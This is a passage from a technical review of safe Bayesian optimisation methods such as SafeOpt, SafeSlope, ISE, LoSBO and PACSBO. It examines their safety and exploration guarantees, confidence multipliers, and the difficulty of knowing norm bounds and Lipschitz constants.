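This condition concerns the true value at the new input x′, whereas SafeOpt's reachability condition concerns the true value at the measured input x. It is sufficient for certification but not necessary. In the example with b = 2, it guarantees certification only if the neighbour's value is at least 0.20, but a value of about 0.10 at the seed is usually enough.

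Repeating this step from one input to the next would give a reachable set without L. The difficulty is that a valid multiplier b_t grows during the run, so the set keeps changing. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the norm bound B is 1 and δ is 0.01, and the algorithm uses the log-determinant multiplier and measures only the seed. The neighbour's value then has to meet the following requirement:

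| Readings of the seed | Multiplier | Value that guarantees certification |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.10 | 0.74 |
| 3,000 | 5.67 | 0.59 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.26 | 0.63 |

The requirement falls at first because the algorithm learns the value at the seed. It later rises because the multiplier grows while the kernel distance stays the same. A neighbour with a value of 0.60 meets the requirement only between about 400 and 40,000 readings. If the algorithm keeps every input it has certified, this neighbour stays certified after the requirement rises. But the search may not get to an input further along a chain until the multiplier has grown, so which inputs are reachable depends on how quickly the search proceeds.

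A valid multiplier needs the norm bound B, which already implies a Lipschitz constant, so anyone who trusts B enough to use a valid band can also use the Lipschitz rule without guessing L separately. This weakens the argument that L is an extra burden. For this kernel, the implied constant is B divided by the length scale, or 5 when B = 1. With L = 5, a seed known exactly needs a value of only 0.05 to certify its neighbour, while the GP-only rule with a multiplier of 5.67 needs about 0.28.

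### Where the exploration proof breaks

SafeOpt's exploration proof uses one fixed formula both to certify inputs and to define the reachable set, so narrow intervals force the safe set to expand. The GP-only rule has no such formula. The seed with a value of 0.08 has an interval of almost zero width, but its neighbour remains uncertified, even though that neighbour belongs to the old reachable set for L = 1.

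The safe set can also grow beyond the old reachable set. With a value of 0.11 at the seed and L = 12, the GP-only rule certifies the neighbour, but the Lipschitz rule could not do so even with perfect knowledge of the function. The size of the reachable set therefore no longer limits the number of expansions, as the old proof requires. This is easy to fix, because the number of expansions still cannot exceed the number of inputs in the domain.

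Expanders also need a new definition. Dropping the Lipschitz rule amounts to setting L to infinity, as Sui and colleagues suggest for practical use, and no input can then pass the original expander test, u_t(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h. An otherwise unchanged algorithm would measure only maximisers and might not explore the edge of the safe set.

Berkenkamp and colleagues replace the test with a hypothetical measurement. For each certified input x, they add an imaginary noiseless reading equal to the upper bound u_t(x), recompute the model, and count the uncertified inputs whose lower bounds would reach the threshold. If the count is at least one, x is an expander.

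This test works well as a heuristic but can miss inputs that matter. It treats a high value at x as the best case for certifying other inputs, which is correct under the Lipschitz rule. But in a Gaussian process, a low value at x can raise the prediction elsewhere because it changes the trend.

Take the seeds 0 and 0.01 again, and suppose the grid starts at 0. The algorithm has established that the value at 0.01 is 0.08, but it has never measured 0, where its interval runs from −0.02 to 0.18. With an imaginary reading of 0.18 at 0, the function appears to be falling and the lower bound at 0.02 would be −0.03, so 0 fails the expander test. Yet the true value at 0 is also 0.08, and measuring it accurately would raise the lower bound at 0.02 to 0.07 and certify that input. If some distant input already has a lower bound above 0.18, then 0 is not a maximiser either, and the algorithm does not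 measure it.

The test is also slow, because each candidate requires a new model and new predictions for the uncertified inputs. The algorithm needs only the most uncertain candidate, and Berkenkamp and colleagues use this to save time. Zagorowska and colleagues keep the same definitions but replace the search over the whole grid with a series of numerical optimisation problems.

Finally, the practical version in the SafeOpt-MC paper does not intersect each new confidence interval with the earlier ones, so the safe set can shrink. Suppose the first reading at the seed is 0.50, with noise of standard deviation 0.1 and the kernel above. With b = 2, the algorithm certifies inputs up to 0.04 away, where the lower bound is just above zero. The intervals are widest at that distance, so the algorithm measures there next. If the reading is 0.10, the lower bound at that input drops from 0.04 to −0.02,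 and the input leaves the safe set even though the reading was above the threshold.

Dropping an input this way doesn't make the search less safe, and it can help if an earlier band was wrong. But the exploration proof requires inputs added to the safe set to stay there. The 2016 version always keeps the seeds in the safe set. The first drone paper didn't, so a low reading could leave the set empty.

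### What remains of the optimality clause

A weaker guarantee still holds if the confidence band is correct and no maximiser has an interval wider than ε: the recommended input's value is at most ε below that of the best input the algorithm has certified. This follows from the part of the argument for SafeOpt's stopping rule that uses neither L nor expanders.

The algorithm must also reach such a round even if its intervals are not intersected and its safe set changes, because the earlier limit on the number of wide rounds depends only on the posterior variances. In the worked case, there is a round by the 365th evaluation in which no expander or maximiser has an interval wider than ε. The user can recognise this round from the interval widths and keep its recommendation.

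The guarantee is relative to the inputs the algorithm has certified as safe so far, so if the search is stuck at one seed, recommending that seed satisfies it. The user cannot tell from the confidence interval widths whether the safe set stopped growing because the remaining inputs are unsafe or because the model cannot certify them.

### Using both tests

A less drastic option is the variant that Sui and colleagues proposed in 2015, which certifies x′ if it passes either test, that is, if

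max{l_t(x) − L · d(x, x′), l_t(x′)} ≥ h

for some certified x. In the seed example, this hybrid rule certifies the neighbour at a value of 0.08 if L = 1, through the Lipschitz test, and at 0.11 if L = 12, through the neighbour's own lower bound.

The hybrid keeps a full theorem because it can still use the Lipschitz test. Once the expanders' intervals are narrow, that test certifies everything in the old reachable set. The model's lower bounds can only add inputs, but the theorem requires the longer waiting time mentioned earlier, which depends on the size of the whole domain. Sui and colleagues expect the more aggressive expansion to help in some applications and to make the algorithm less sensitive to L.

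Safety now depends on both the band and L, because either test can certify an input. Overestimating L does not compromise safety, but it weakens the benchmark. With L = ∞, the reachable set contains only the seeds, so the hybrid theorem still holds but guarantees only a recommendation within ε of the best seed. A user with a cautious upper bound on L is therefore better off including it, because the bound keeps the benchmark meaningful and the model can still certify inputs that the Lipschitz test misses.

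### SafeSlope

Lau, Srivastava and Bopardikar (2023), in *A Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Approach to Safe Controller Design*, replace the single constant L with slopes estimated from the model. Their algorithm, SafeSlope, forms a confidence interval for the slope between each pair of neighbouring grid points. It takes the steepest slope in the interval, in either direction, and keeps the smallest such limit found so far. If this limit is m_t(x, x′), a certified x certifies its neighbour x′ when

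l_t(x) − m_t(x, x′) · d(x, x′) ≥ h.

The paper minimises a cost that must stay below a limit, so the signs here are reversed.

Lau and colleagues' theorem assumes that the function is a random draw from the Gaussian process on a finite grid, so the guarantee is Bayesian. The function leaves its confidence band with probability at most δ_f, and the slopes exceed their limits with probability at most δ_m. All trials are therefore safe with probability at least 1 − δ_f − δ_m. With probability at least 1 − δ_f, the recommendation is within ε of a benchmark after a waiting time of the same form as SafeOpt's. This optimality guarantee doesn't require the slope limits to be correct, just as SafeOpt's doesn't require the true Lipschitz constant. They also adapt the constant in the waiting time to kernels whose prior variance is not 1.

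Unlike SafeOpt's reachable set, SafeSlope's depends on the slope limits that the algorithm learns during the run, so two runs on the same function can have different benchmarks. If the algorithm learns little about the slopes, the reachable set is small and the guarantee is easier to satisfy.

The proof of the waiting time also has a gap. Lau and colleagues reuse SafeOpt's argument that if any reachable input is still uncertified, at least one uncertified input is reachable in a single step now. This holds for a fixed L, but SafeSlope's reachable set includes inputs that become reachable only after the slope limits have tightened, perhaps thousands of rounds later. The formula for the waiting time leaves out the time needed to learn the slopes, though this gap does not affect the safety statement.

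SafeSlope does not certify more points than the GP-only rule either, if both use the same multiplier and current intervals. The lower bound at x, minus the steepest plausible fall to x′, can never exceed the model's lower bound at x′. In the seed example, the slope interval extends to about 10 in either direction, so SafeSlope also gives −0.02 for a seed value of 0.08. Its advantage is that its rule resembles SafeOpt's closely enough to reuse most of SafeOpt's proof.

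Lau and colleagues tested SafeSlope by tuning two gains of a simulated linear system on a 26-by-26 grid, with 10 different seed sets and 150 iterations. The proof requires intersecting the confidence intervals, but the experiments skipped this step because the results were better without it. Both failure probabilities were 0.1, so even if the theorem had applied, it would have guaranteed safety with a probability of only 80%. Some trials were unsafe, though fewer were when the model also included data from an approximate simulation. SafeSlope with such data had the fewest unsafe trials on average. The method it was compared with measured the most uncertain input anywhere in a GP-only safe set, so the two methods differed in how they chose trials as well as in how they certified safety.

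### Information-theoretic safe exploration

*Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (Bottero, Luis et al., 2022) keeps the GP-only rule but changes how the algorithm explores. Its method, ISE, pairs each certified input x, which it could measure, with any input z whose safety might be in doubt. It calculates how much a reading at x would reduce, on average, the uncertainty about whether z is safe, then measures the x from the most informative pair. This calculation replaces the expander test. Because it averages over possible readings, it does not assume that a high reading is always the helpful one.

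Bottero and colleagues explain in their 2022 paper why a theorem like SafeOpt's is hard to get. A Gaussian process's predictions at new inputs depend on the noisy readings, so a reachable set defined through the model tends to vary from run to run. They therefore prove instead that if the safe set stops growing at some point and the posterior mean stays bounded, the posterior variance eventually falls below any chosen level at every certified input. Under these conditions, the algorithm can't leave part of its safe set uncertain forever when learning more might have led to an expansion. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the algorithm will certify any particular input outside the seed set.

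The bound on how long this takes contains the factor exp(0.46M²/v), where M limits the posterior mean and v is the target variance. With M = 1, noise of standard deviation 0.1, 5 units of information and a target standard deviation of 0.05, the bound exceeds 10⁸⁰ evaluations. It is this large because another reading at an input far above the threshold reveals almost nothing about whether the input is safe. ISE therefore assigns little value to evaluating such inputs, but the theorem guarantees low variance there too.

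In their 2024 paper, Bottero and colleagues aim to guarantee exploration of a set that does not depend on the run. This is the reachable set described earlier. Each step adds to the current set S the inputs that every model with a correct band and an error of at most ε on S would certify. Their first theorem states that on a finite domain, with probability at least 1 − δ, ISE eventually certifies everything reachable by repeating this step. The time this takes is at most the number of truly safe inputs times a factor that contains the same exponential as before.

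They prove in their second theorem that ISE, combined with a rule for finding the optimum, eventually certifies the best reachable input and reduces the posterior standard deviation there to at most ε. The theorem doesn't include a rule for choosing which input to recommend. If the user recommends the input with the highest lower bound, as in SafeOpt, that input's value is at most 2b_t ε below the benchmark while the band is correct.

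With a constant multiplier of 2, this reachable set is meaningful. In the seed example, the slope condition above implies that the set includes the neighbour if the neighbour's true value is at least 0.20 + 2ε. The set excludes the neighbour if the seed's value is 0.08, because a model given the seed's exact value does not certify the neighbour.

The definition allows data sets of any length, collected anywhere, which is a serious flaw when a valid multiplier grows without limit. Suppose the norm bound is 1 and the grid also contains a distant input that is almost unrelated to the seed and its neighbour. The definition permits a data set that starts with enough readings at the distant input to push the multiplier above 20, then continues with readings at the seed until the seed's interval is narrow. If the readings equal the true values, the band is correct throughout. The neighbour's standard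 deviation is still about 0.05, so its band extends more than 1 either side of a mean that is at most 1. This model never certifies the neighbour, whatever the neighbour's true value.

An input counts as reachable only if every permitted model certifies it, so the neighbour is not reachable. The same argument excludes every other input that has an almost unrelated input somewhere on the grid. The reachable set then contains only the seed, and both theorems become trivial. Limiting the length of the data sets, or requiring them to come from the current set S, would rule out this example, but the proofs would have to work with the new definition.

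Exploration without L looks better in the experiments, although they used a constant multiplier. Bottero and colleagues compared ISE with StageOpt's exploration stage and with the hypothetical-measurement test on 100 random functions of two variables, with 100 evaluations each. All the methods certified inputs by the GP-only rule. ISE enlarged the safe set at least as fast as the best version of StageOpt, and about as fast as the hypothetical-measurement test. In a simulated pendulum task, ISE eventually certified the entire truly safe region.

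StageOpt still used L here to pick expanders, and its results depended heavily on the value chosen. Bottero and colleagues illustrate this with the function exp(−x) + 0.05 and a threshold of 0, for which every input is safe. If L was too low, almost every input counted as an expander, and StageOpt wasted trials on the left, where the function is far above the threshold. If L was too high, no expanders remained once the search reached the low values on the right, and exploration stopped early.

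## Guessed confidence multipliers and unknown norm bounds

SafeOpt's safety guarantee requires a valid confidence multiplier, but published experiments usually use a constant. Fiedler and colleagues list constants of 2 for the drone, 3 for GoSafe and 4 for GoSafeOpt, and know of no earlier implementation of a SafeOpt-type algorithm that used a valid formula. No constant is valid for every function, because the multiplier must be at least as large as the function's norm.

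Berkenkamp and colleagues defend constant multipliers by arguing that they roughly limit the risk per iteration. This holds if the function is a random draw from the Gaussian process, the noise is Gaussian and the kernel is right. Given the readings so far, the function's value at any input is then normally distributed, with a 2.3% chance of lying more than 2 standard deviations below the mean. The algorithm picks its next input using only those readings, so the choice does not change this probability. If the current lower bound at the chosen input is at least h, the trial therefore has at most a 2.3% chance of being unsafe.

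| Constant multiplier | Risk per trial, at most | Risk over 30 trials, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 68% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 4.0% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.1% |

The last column combines the risks of the individual trials. If every trial carried an independent risk of 2.3%, the chance of at least one violation in 30 trials would be 50%.

The defence fails for a fixed function. In the earlier example, the seed and its neighbour are 0.01 apart, the length scale is 0.2 and the threshold is 0. If the value at the seed is 0.11, the GP-only rule with a multiplier of 2 certifies the neighbour once the algorithm has measured the seed accurately enough. But a function with norm 10 can have the value 0.11 at the seed and −0.39 at the neighbour. On that function, the algorithm eventually certifies an unsafe input in almost every run.

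### What a clean run can show

In the drone experiment with a linear controller, Berkenkamp and colleagues used a multiplier of 2, and none of the 30 evaluations was unsafe. This shows that the method can work on real hardware, but one clean run is little evidence of how often it fails, since an algorithm that violated the threshold in half of its runs would still produce a clean run half the time. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of runs contain a violation would take 299 runs, all of them clean. If the 30 flights had been independent trials with equal risk, they would rule out only a risk above 9.5% per flight at that confidence level.

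How cautious a multiplier is also depends on the kernel. Close to a well-measured input, halving the length scale widens the band about as much as doubling the multiplier. The drone's length scale of 0.05 was short compared with the range of 0.7 for each gain, so a multiplier of 2 was more cautious than it would have been with a longer length scale.

### Failure rates on functions with a known norm

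Fiedler and colleagues could measure failure rates because they generated the test functions themselves. They built 100 random functions on the interval from 0 to 1, each with a norm of exactly 10 under a squared-exponential kernel, and ran each algorithm 10,000 times per function. They set the safety threshold a fifth of a standard deviation below each function's average value, so that part of the interval was usually unsafe. They set the algorithms' Lipschitz constant L to 10% more than the steepest slope found on a fine grid.

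The table's figures come from the published version of the paper. Real-β-SafeOpt is the original SafeOpt with the log-determinant multiplier, and LoSBO is the algorithm that certifies inputs from single readings. Performance is how far the best-looking certified input lies above the threshold, as a percentage of the same distance for the true optimum.

| Algorithm and setting | Runs that did not start | Runs with a violation | The same, worst function | Final performance |
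|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, b = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO, b = 2 | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

With B = 2.5, the multiplier is above 2.5 in every round, so this confidence band is more cautious than one with a constant multiplier of 2. It still fails in 13.38% of runs on the worst function, even though δ is 1%. With B set to the correct norm, there were no violations, but almost a third of the runs never got started. Doubling B for extra safety raises that share to more than two thirds.

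Even the 28.62% is consistent with the claim about risk per iteration. If these runs had 20 trials, as in the paper's main comparison, it would correspond to about 1.7% per trial, which is below 2.3%. But a limit on risk per iteration gives little protection to a machine that cannot survive a single violation.

Another of their experiments weakens the defence more. For each of 100 functions with norm 10, they generated 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy readings and checked whether a band with multiplier 2 contained the whole function. On average, the band failed for 2,727 of a function's 10,000 data sets, with a standard deviation of 3,882 across functions. That is close to 4,453, the largest standard deviation possible with that average, which would occur only if the band always failed on some functions and never on the others. So whether the band fails depends mainly on the function, and an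 engineer with a difficult function can't expect the average failure rate.

Fiedler and colleagues consider it meaningless to compare the performance of constant and valid multipliers, because the two solve different problems. An engineer who finds a good constant by trial and error has already run trials without a safety guarantee. They conclude that SafeOpt-type algorithms, as used in practice, are cautious but do not enforce hard safety constraints.

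### Why nobody knows the norm

A valid multiplier requires a value for the norm bound B, and Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive that value from realistic engineering knowledge except in trivial cases. There are many formulas for the norm. For suitable kernels, it equals a weighted sum of squared coefficients, or an energy that penalises high frequencies. These formulas show which functions have large norms, but an engineer rarely knows the frequency content of a score that nobody has measured yet.

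Other formulas use the function's values at finitely many inputs. The smallest norm of any function through those values is a lower bound on the true norm, and it never falls as inputs are added. Exact measurements can therefore prove that B is too small but not that it is large enough, because the function may change abruptly between measured inputs. With noisy measurements, even the lower bound is uncertain.

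Knowing a function's range and slope does not help bound its norm. Under the squared-exponential kernel, any function with a kink has infinite norm on an interval, however gentle its slope. A constant score of 1 also has infinite norm, even though it is about the easiest function to explore safely. On a finite grid these norms are finite, but they grow without limit as the grid gets finer.

Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, point out that for many kernels, functions in the kernel's space can approximate the true function arbitrarily closely. This makes it reasonable to assume that the space is rich enough, but it doesn't provide the norm bound B, because the norms of these approximations may grow without limit as they get closer to the true function.

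The problem is less familiar elsewhere in machine learning because many kernel methods only need the norm to be finite. Users never have to enter a value for it, though the theorems may mention it. SafeOpt uses the norm bound B in the algorithm itself, so B has to be right before the first trial.

### Kernel settings fitted during the run

The norm also depends on the kernel, so a B that is correct for one length scale may be wrong for another. Take the toy problem's hidden function exp(−x²) on an interval, with the kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/w²) of width w.

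| Kernel width w | Norm of the hidden function |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.23 |
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 1.3 | 1.18 |
| 1.4 | 1.89 |
| √2 (about 1.414) or more | Infinite |

If the user overestimates the kernel's width by 42%, no value of B is valid on the interval. Fiedler and colleagues warn that choosing the right family of kernels is not enough if its settings are wrong.

The published paper tested a length scale four times too long, with Matérn kernels and otherwise correct settings. It reports violations in 12.57% of all runs, but in only 943 of 10,000 runs, or 9.43%, on the worst function. An average cannot exceed the worst case, so at least one of these figures is wrong. If either is right, the violation rate on the worst function was at least 9.43%, far above the permitted 1%. A length scale five times too short worsened the search's performance. A squared-exponential kernel for Matérn functions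 made almost no difference when the length scale was correct.

In ordinary Bayesian optimisation, users often fit the kernel's settings to the readings as they arrive. The proof of the confidence band doesn't allow for this, because it uses the kernel to determine how the gambler spreads the stake before seeing any noise. If the readings influence the kernel, the stake may not be a supermartingale, and the limit on its growth no longer applies.

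Fitting is especially risky in a safe search because all the readings come from the safe region, where the function may be unusually smooth. The 2025 paper by Tokmak and colleagues gives the example of a system whose state is multiplied by a number a at every step. With a = 0.9999, a state of 1 shrinks to 0.00005 after 100,000 steps. With a = 1.0001, it grows to about 22,000. A score based on the distance from zero would look flat for stable settings and drop sharply just beyond them.

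In the toy problem, a bad fit can cause a violation on the second trial. Suppose the user fits a width of 6 instead of 1. After one reading of 1.00 at the seed, the GP-only rule with a multiplier of 2 gives a lower bound of 0.34 at the input 1.25. This is above the threshold of 0.3, so the algorithm certifies 1.25 and −1.25 as safe. These inputs have the widest intervals, so the algorithm tries one of them next. The true value there is 0.21, which is unsafe. With the correct width, the same rule would not have certified any new input.

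Some methods adapt the kernel in the cautious direction. According to Tokmak and colleagues, a 2019 algorithm by Berkenkamp and colleagues gradually shortens the length scale and raises the norm bound, so that the function space eventually contains the true function. But the algorithm has no safety guarantee. Nobody knows when the function space will contain the true function, and until it does, the band may be too narrow.

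### LoSBO: safety without the model

LoSBO avoids the problem by taking the Gaussian process out of the certification rule. It certifies an input when a single reading, minus the noise bound E and the largest drop that L allows between the measured point and that input, is at least h. Its safety proof does not involve the kernel, so the user can refit the kernel at any time. The proof also works with other limits on how far the function can drop over a given distance, including some that allow an infinitely steep slope at isolated points.

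In the comparison above, LoSBO had the best final performance and no violations. Fiedler and colleagues attribute the performance to its multiplier of 2, which was too small for functions of norm 10 and made the search overly optimistic, though not unsafe.

LoSBO lacks SafeOpt's optimality guarantee because its rule for certifying points as safe does not use the confidence intervals that SafeOpt's exploration proof relies on. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore in some pathological cases, though they saw no such failures in their experiments.

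Following the advice to set E to twice the true noise bound prevents false alarms, but it can also stop LoSBO from certifying an input that SafeOpt can certify. Suppose the threshold is 0, L is 0.5 and the noise never exceeds 0.1, so E is 0.2. Input A has a value of 0.55, and input B is one unit away. LoSBO needs a reading of at least 0.7 at A to certify B, but no reading there can exceed 0.65. SafeOpt can average its readings of A and certify B once the lower bound at A reaches 0.5.

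LoSBO also needs a grid, which becomes impractical with more than about three parameters. Fiedler and colleagues therefore propose LoS-GP-UCB. Each reading y implies that a ball of radius (y − E − h)/L around the tried input is safe, and the algorithm searches each ball for the highest upper confidence bound with a standard numerical optimiser. On one-dimensional functions it did slightly worse than LoSBO but better than Real-β-SafeOpt, and the paper also tests it on functions with up to ten parameters. It has the same safety guarantee as LoSBO, and also lacks an exploration theorem.

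### Estimating the norm from data

*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) keeps the norm-based band but estimates B during the search. Its algorithm generates random functions that fit the readings, each a weighted sum of kernel bumps. The bumps at the tried inputs get the weights that make the function fit, and the others get random positions and random weights between −a and a. The user chooses a and the number of bumps.

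Their theorem assumes that the true norm is no larger than the average norm of all such random functions. If B is at least the average over q of them plus a margin of

(largest possible norm − smallest possible norm) · √(log(2/δ) / (2q)),

then B is at least the true norm with probability 1 − δ. With δ = 0.1 and q = 5,000, the margin is 1.7% of the range. So δ covers only the error from averaging 5,000 random functions instead of infinitely many. It does not cover the possibility that the true function is wilder than the random ones, which is the real danger. The paper leaves a proof of safety to future work.

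The user's settings also largely determine the first estimates. Before the readings constrain them, random functions with N bumps have a root-mean-square norm of a√(N/3) if the prior variance is 1, or 5.8 for the usual settings of a = 1 and N = 100. In one experiment the true norm was 2, but a was 0.04, which gives a root-mean-square norm of only 0.23. SafeOpt with B = 0.4 sampled unsafe inputs in this experiment, while PACSBO did not. But Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that their bound means little when a is so small. PACSBO can still get a reasonable value from a neural network trained to predict norms, but that prediction is not guaranteed to be correct.

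The 2025 algorithm replaces the average with a high percentile. It assumes that in each round, given the readings, the true norm and the norms of the random functions are drawn independently from the same distribution. With the paper's settings, it generates 1,000 random functions, discards the ones with the largest norms (just under 80), and takes the largest remaining norm as B_t. Under this assumption, with 99% confidence over the draw of random functions, B_t is at least the true norm with probability 90%. The algorithm uses B_t in the band and, with the kernel distance, in place of L.

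The paper's safety theorem guarantees, with the same 99% confidence, that all trials are safe with probability at least 0.9 × 0.99, or 89.1%. The paper has no optimality theorem. Tokmak and colleagues concede that their assumption essentially makes the guarantee Bayesian, since nobody can draw samples from the process that produced the true function.

When B_t can fall as data accumulate, this assumption does not justify the step from one round to the whole run. Suppose each trial revealed one more decimal digit of the true norm, and the random norms were spread evenly over the values still possible. The assumption would hold in every round, but in each round there would also be about an 8% chance that the true norm lies above the cut-off. Over 20 rounds, the chance of underestimating the norm at least once would be about 80%.

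The formulas in the paper's main text also use inconsistent model noise variances, σ for the multiplier and σ² for the posterior. With σ = 0.01, the noise term in the multiplier is 0.37 after one reading, but it would have to be 4.29 to match the posterior. A large B_t may make up the difference, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

In a test on 200 random test functions, the method underestimated the norm only twice. The test favoured the method, because the true norms lay between 1 and 10, while the method's own random functions had a root-mean-square norm of about 13 before the readings constrained them. In a one-dimensional example with a true norm of 5, the algorithm stayed safe and found the optimum, while SafeOpt violated the threshold with a norm bound of B = 1 and was too slow with B = 25. The algorithm also tuned a real pendulum for 30 iterations without a violation.

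Both algorithms also estimate separate norms for smaller regions around the tried inputs. A function that varies sharply only in unsafe regions can have a much smaller norm near the seed, so the search can expand faster. Smaller regions also allow a finer grid, which helped the 2025 algorithm on simulated robots with six and eight parameters. But each region needs its own correct estimate. Three cubes around each of 30 trials, plus the whole domain, make 91 regions, and the 89.1% does not cover all of them together.

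In 2026, Tokmak and colleagues moved further from the original guarantee by dropping the norm and building the band from random functions. They state that existing estimates of the norm or the Lipschitz constant, including their own, either are heuristic or give up the worst-case guarantee for a fixed function. The user must instead choose a distribution for the random coefficients. For the pendulum, they chose a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1.

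*Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* introduces a different kind of misspecification. To speed up the tuning of a new mobile-network antenna, its algorithm adds ten data points from another antenna to the model before running SafeOpt-MC. It picks the antenna whose performance correlates best with the new one's on a different setting. The paper claims formal safety guarantees, but SafeOpt-MC's theorem assumes that every reading comes from the system being tuned, with zero-mean noise. Correlation also ignores constant differences. If the other antenna had better coverage at every setting, its data could make an unsafe setting look safe even if the two antennas correlated perfectly.

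### Is the Lipschitz constant any easier to know?

Tokmak and colleagues object that LoSBO merely replaces one unknown number, the norm bound, with another, the Lipschitz constant L. In the PACSBO paper they write that L and the noise bound are both usually unknown, and in 2025 they described estimating L as about as difficult as estimating the norm. Data cannot determine either L or the norm, because a function can be steeper between the measured inputs than the measurements show. Fiedler and colleagues themselves reject estimating L from trials on the machine, because those trials would already have to be safe.

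*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* argues that engineers can reason about L, which limits how much the score changes when a setting changes by one unit. Control engineers already use such limits, and the paper suggests deriving L from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation. L also stays the same when the user changes the kernel. The original SafeOpt already requires both L and B, so LoSBO removes an assumption about the function for SafeOpt users, although it needs bounded noise. Users of the GP-only rule would have to supply L as a new number.

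This reply is convincing where a physical model or an accurate simulator exists. It is weaker near a stability limit, where the score may fall so steeply that a correct L would stop the search. The engineer can partly avoid this problem by treating every score more than a small margin below h as equal to h minus that margin, which leaves the set of safe inputs unchanged. L then only has to limit the slope where the score is above h or just below it. This clipping does not help with B under a squared-exponential kernel, because it gives the function a kink and therefore an infinite norm on an interval.

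Fiedler and colleagues tested SafeOpt with a norm bound B four times too low, but they always gave LoSBO a Lipschitz constant L about 10% above the true one. Their experiments therefore do not show that a wrong L is less harmful than a wrong B.
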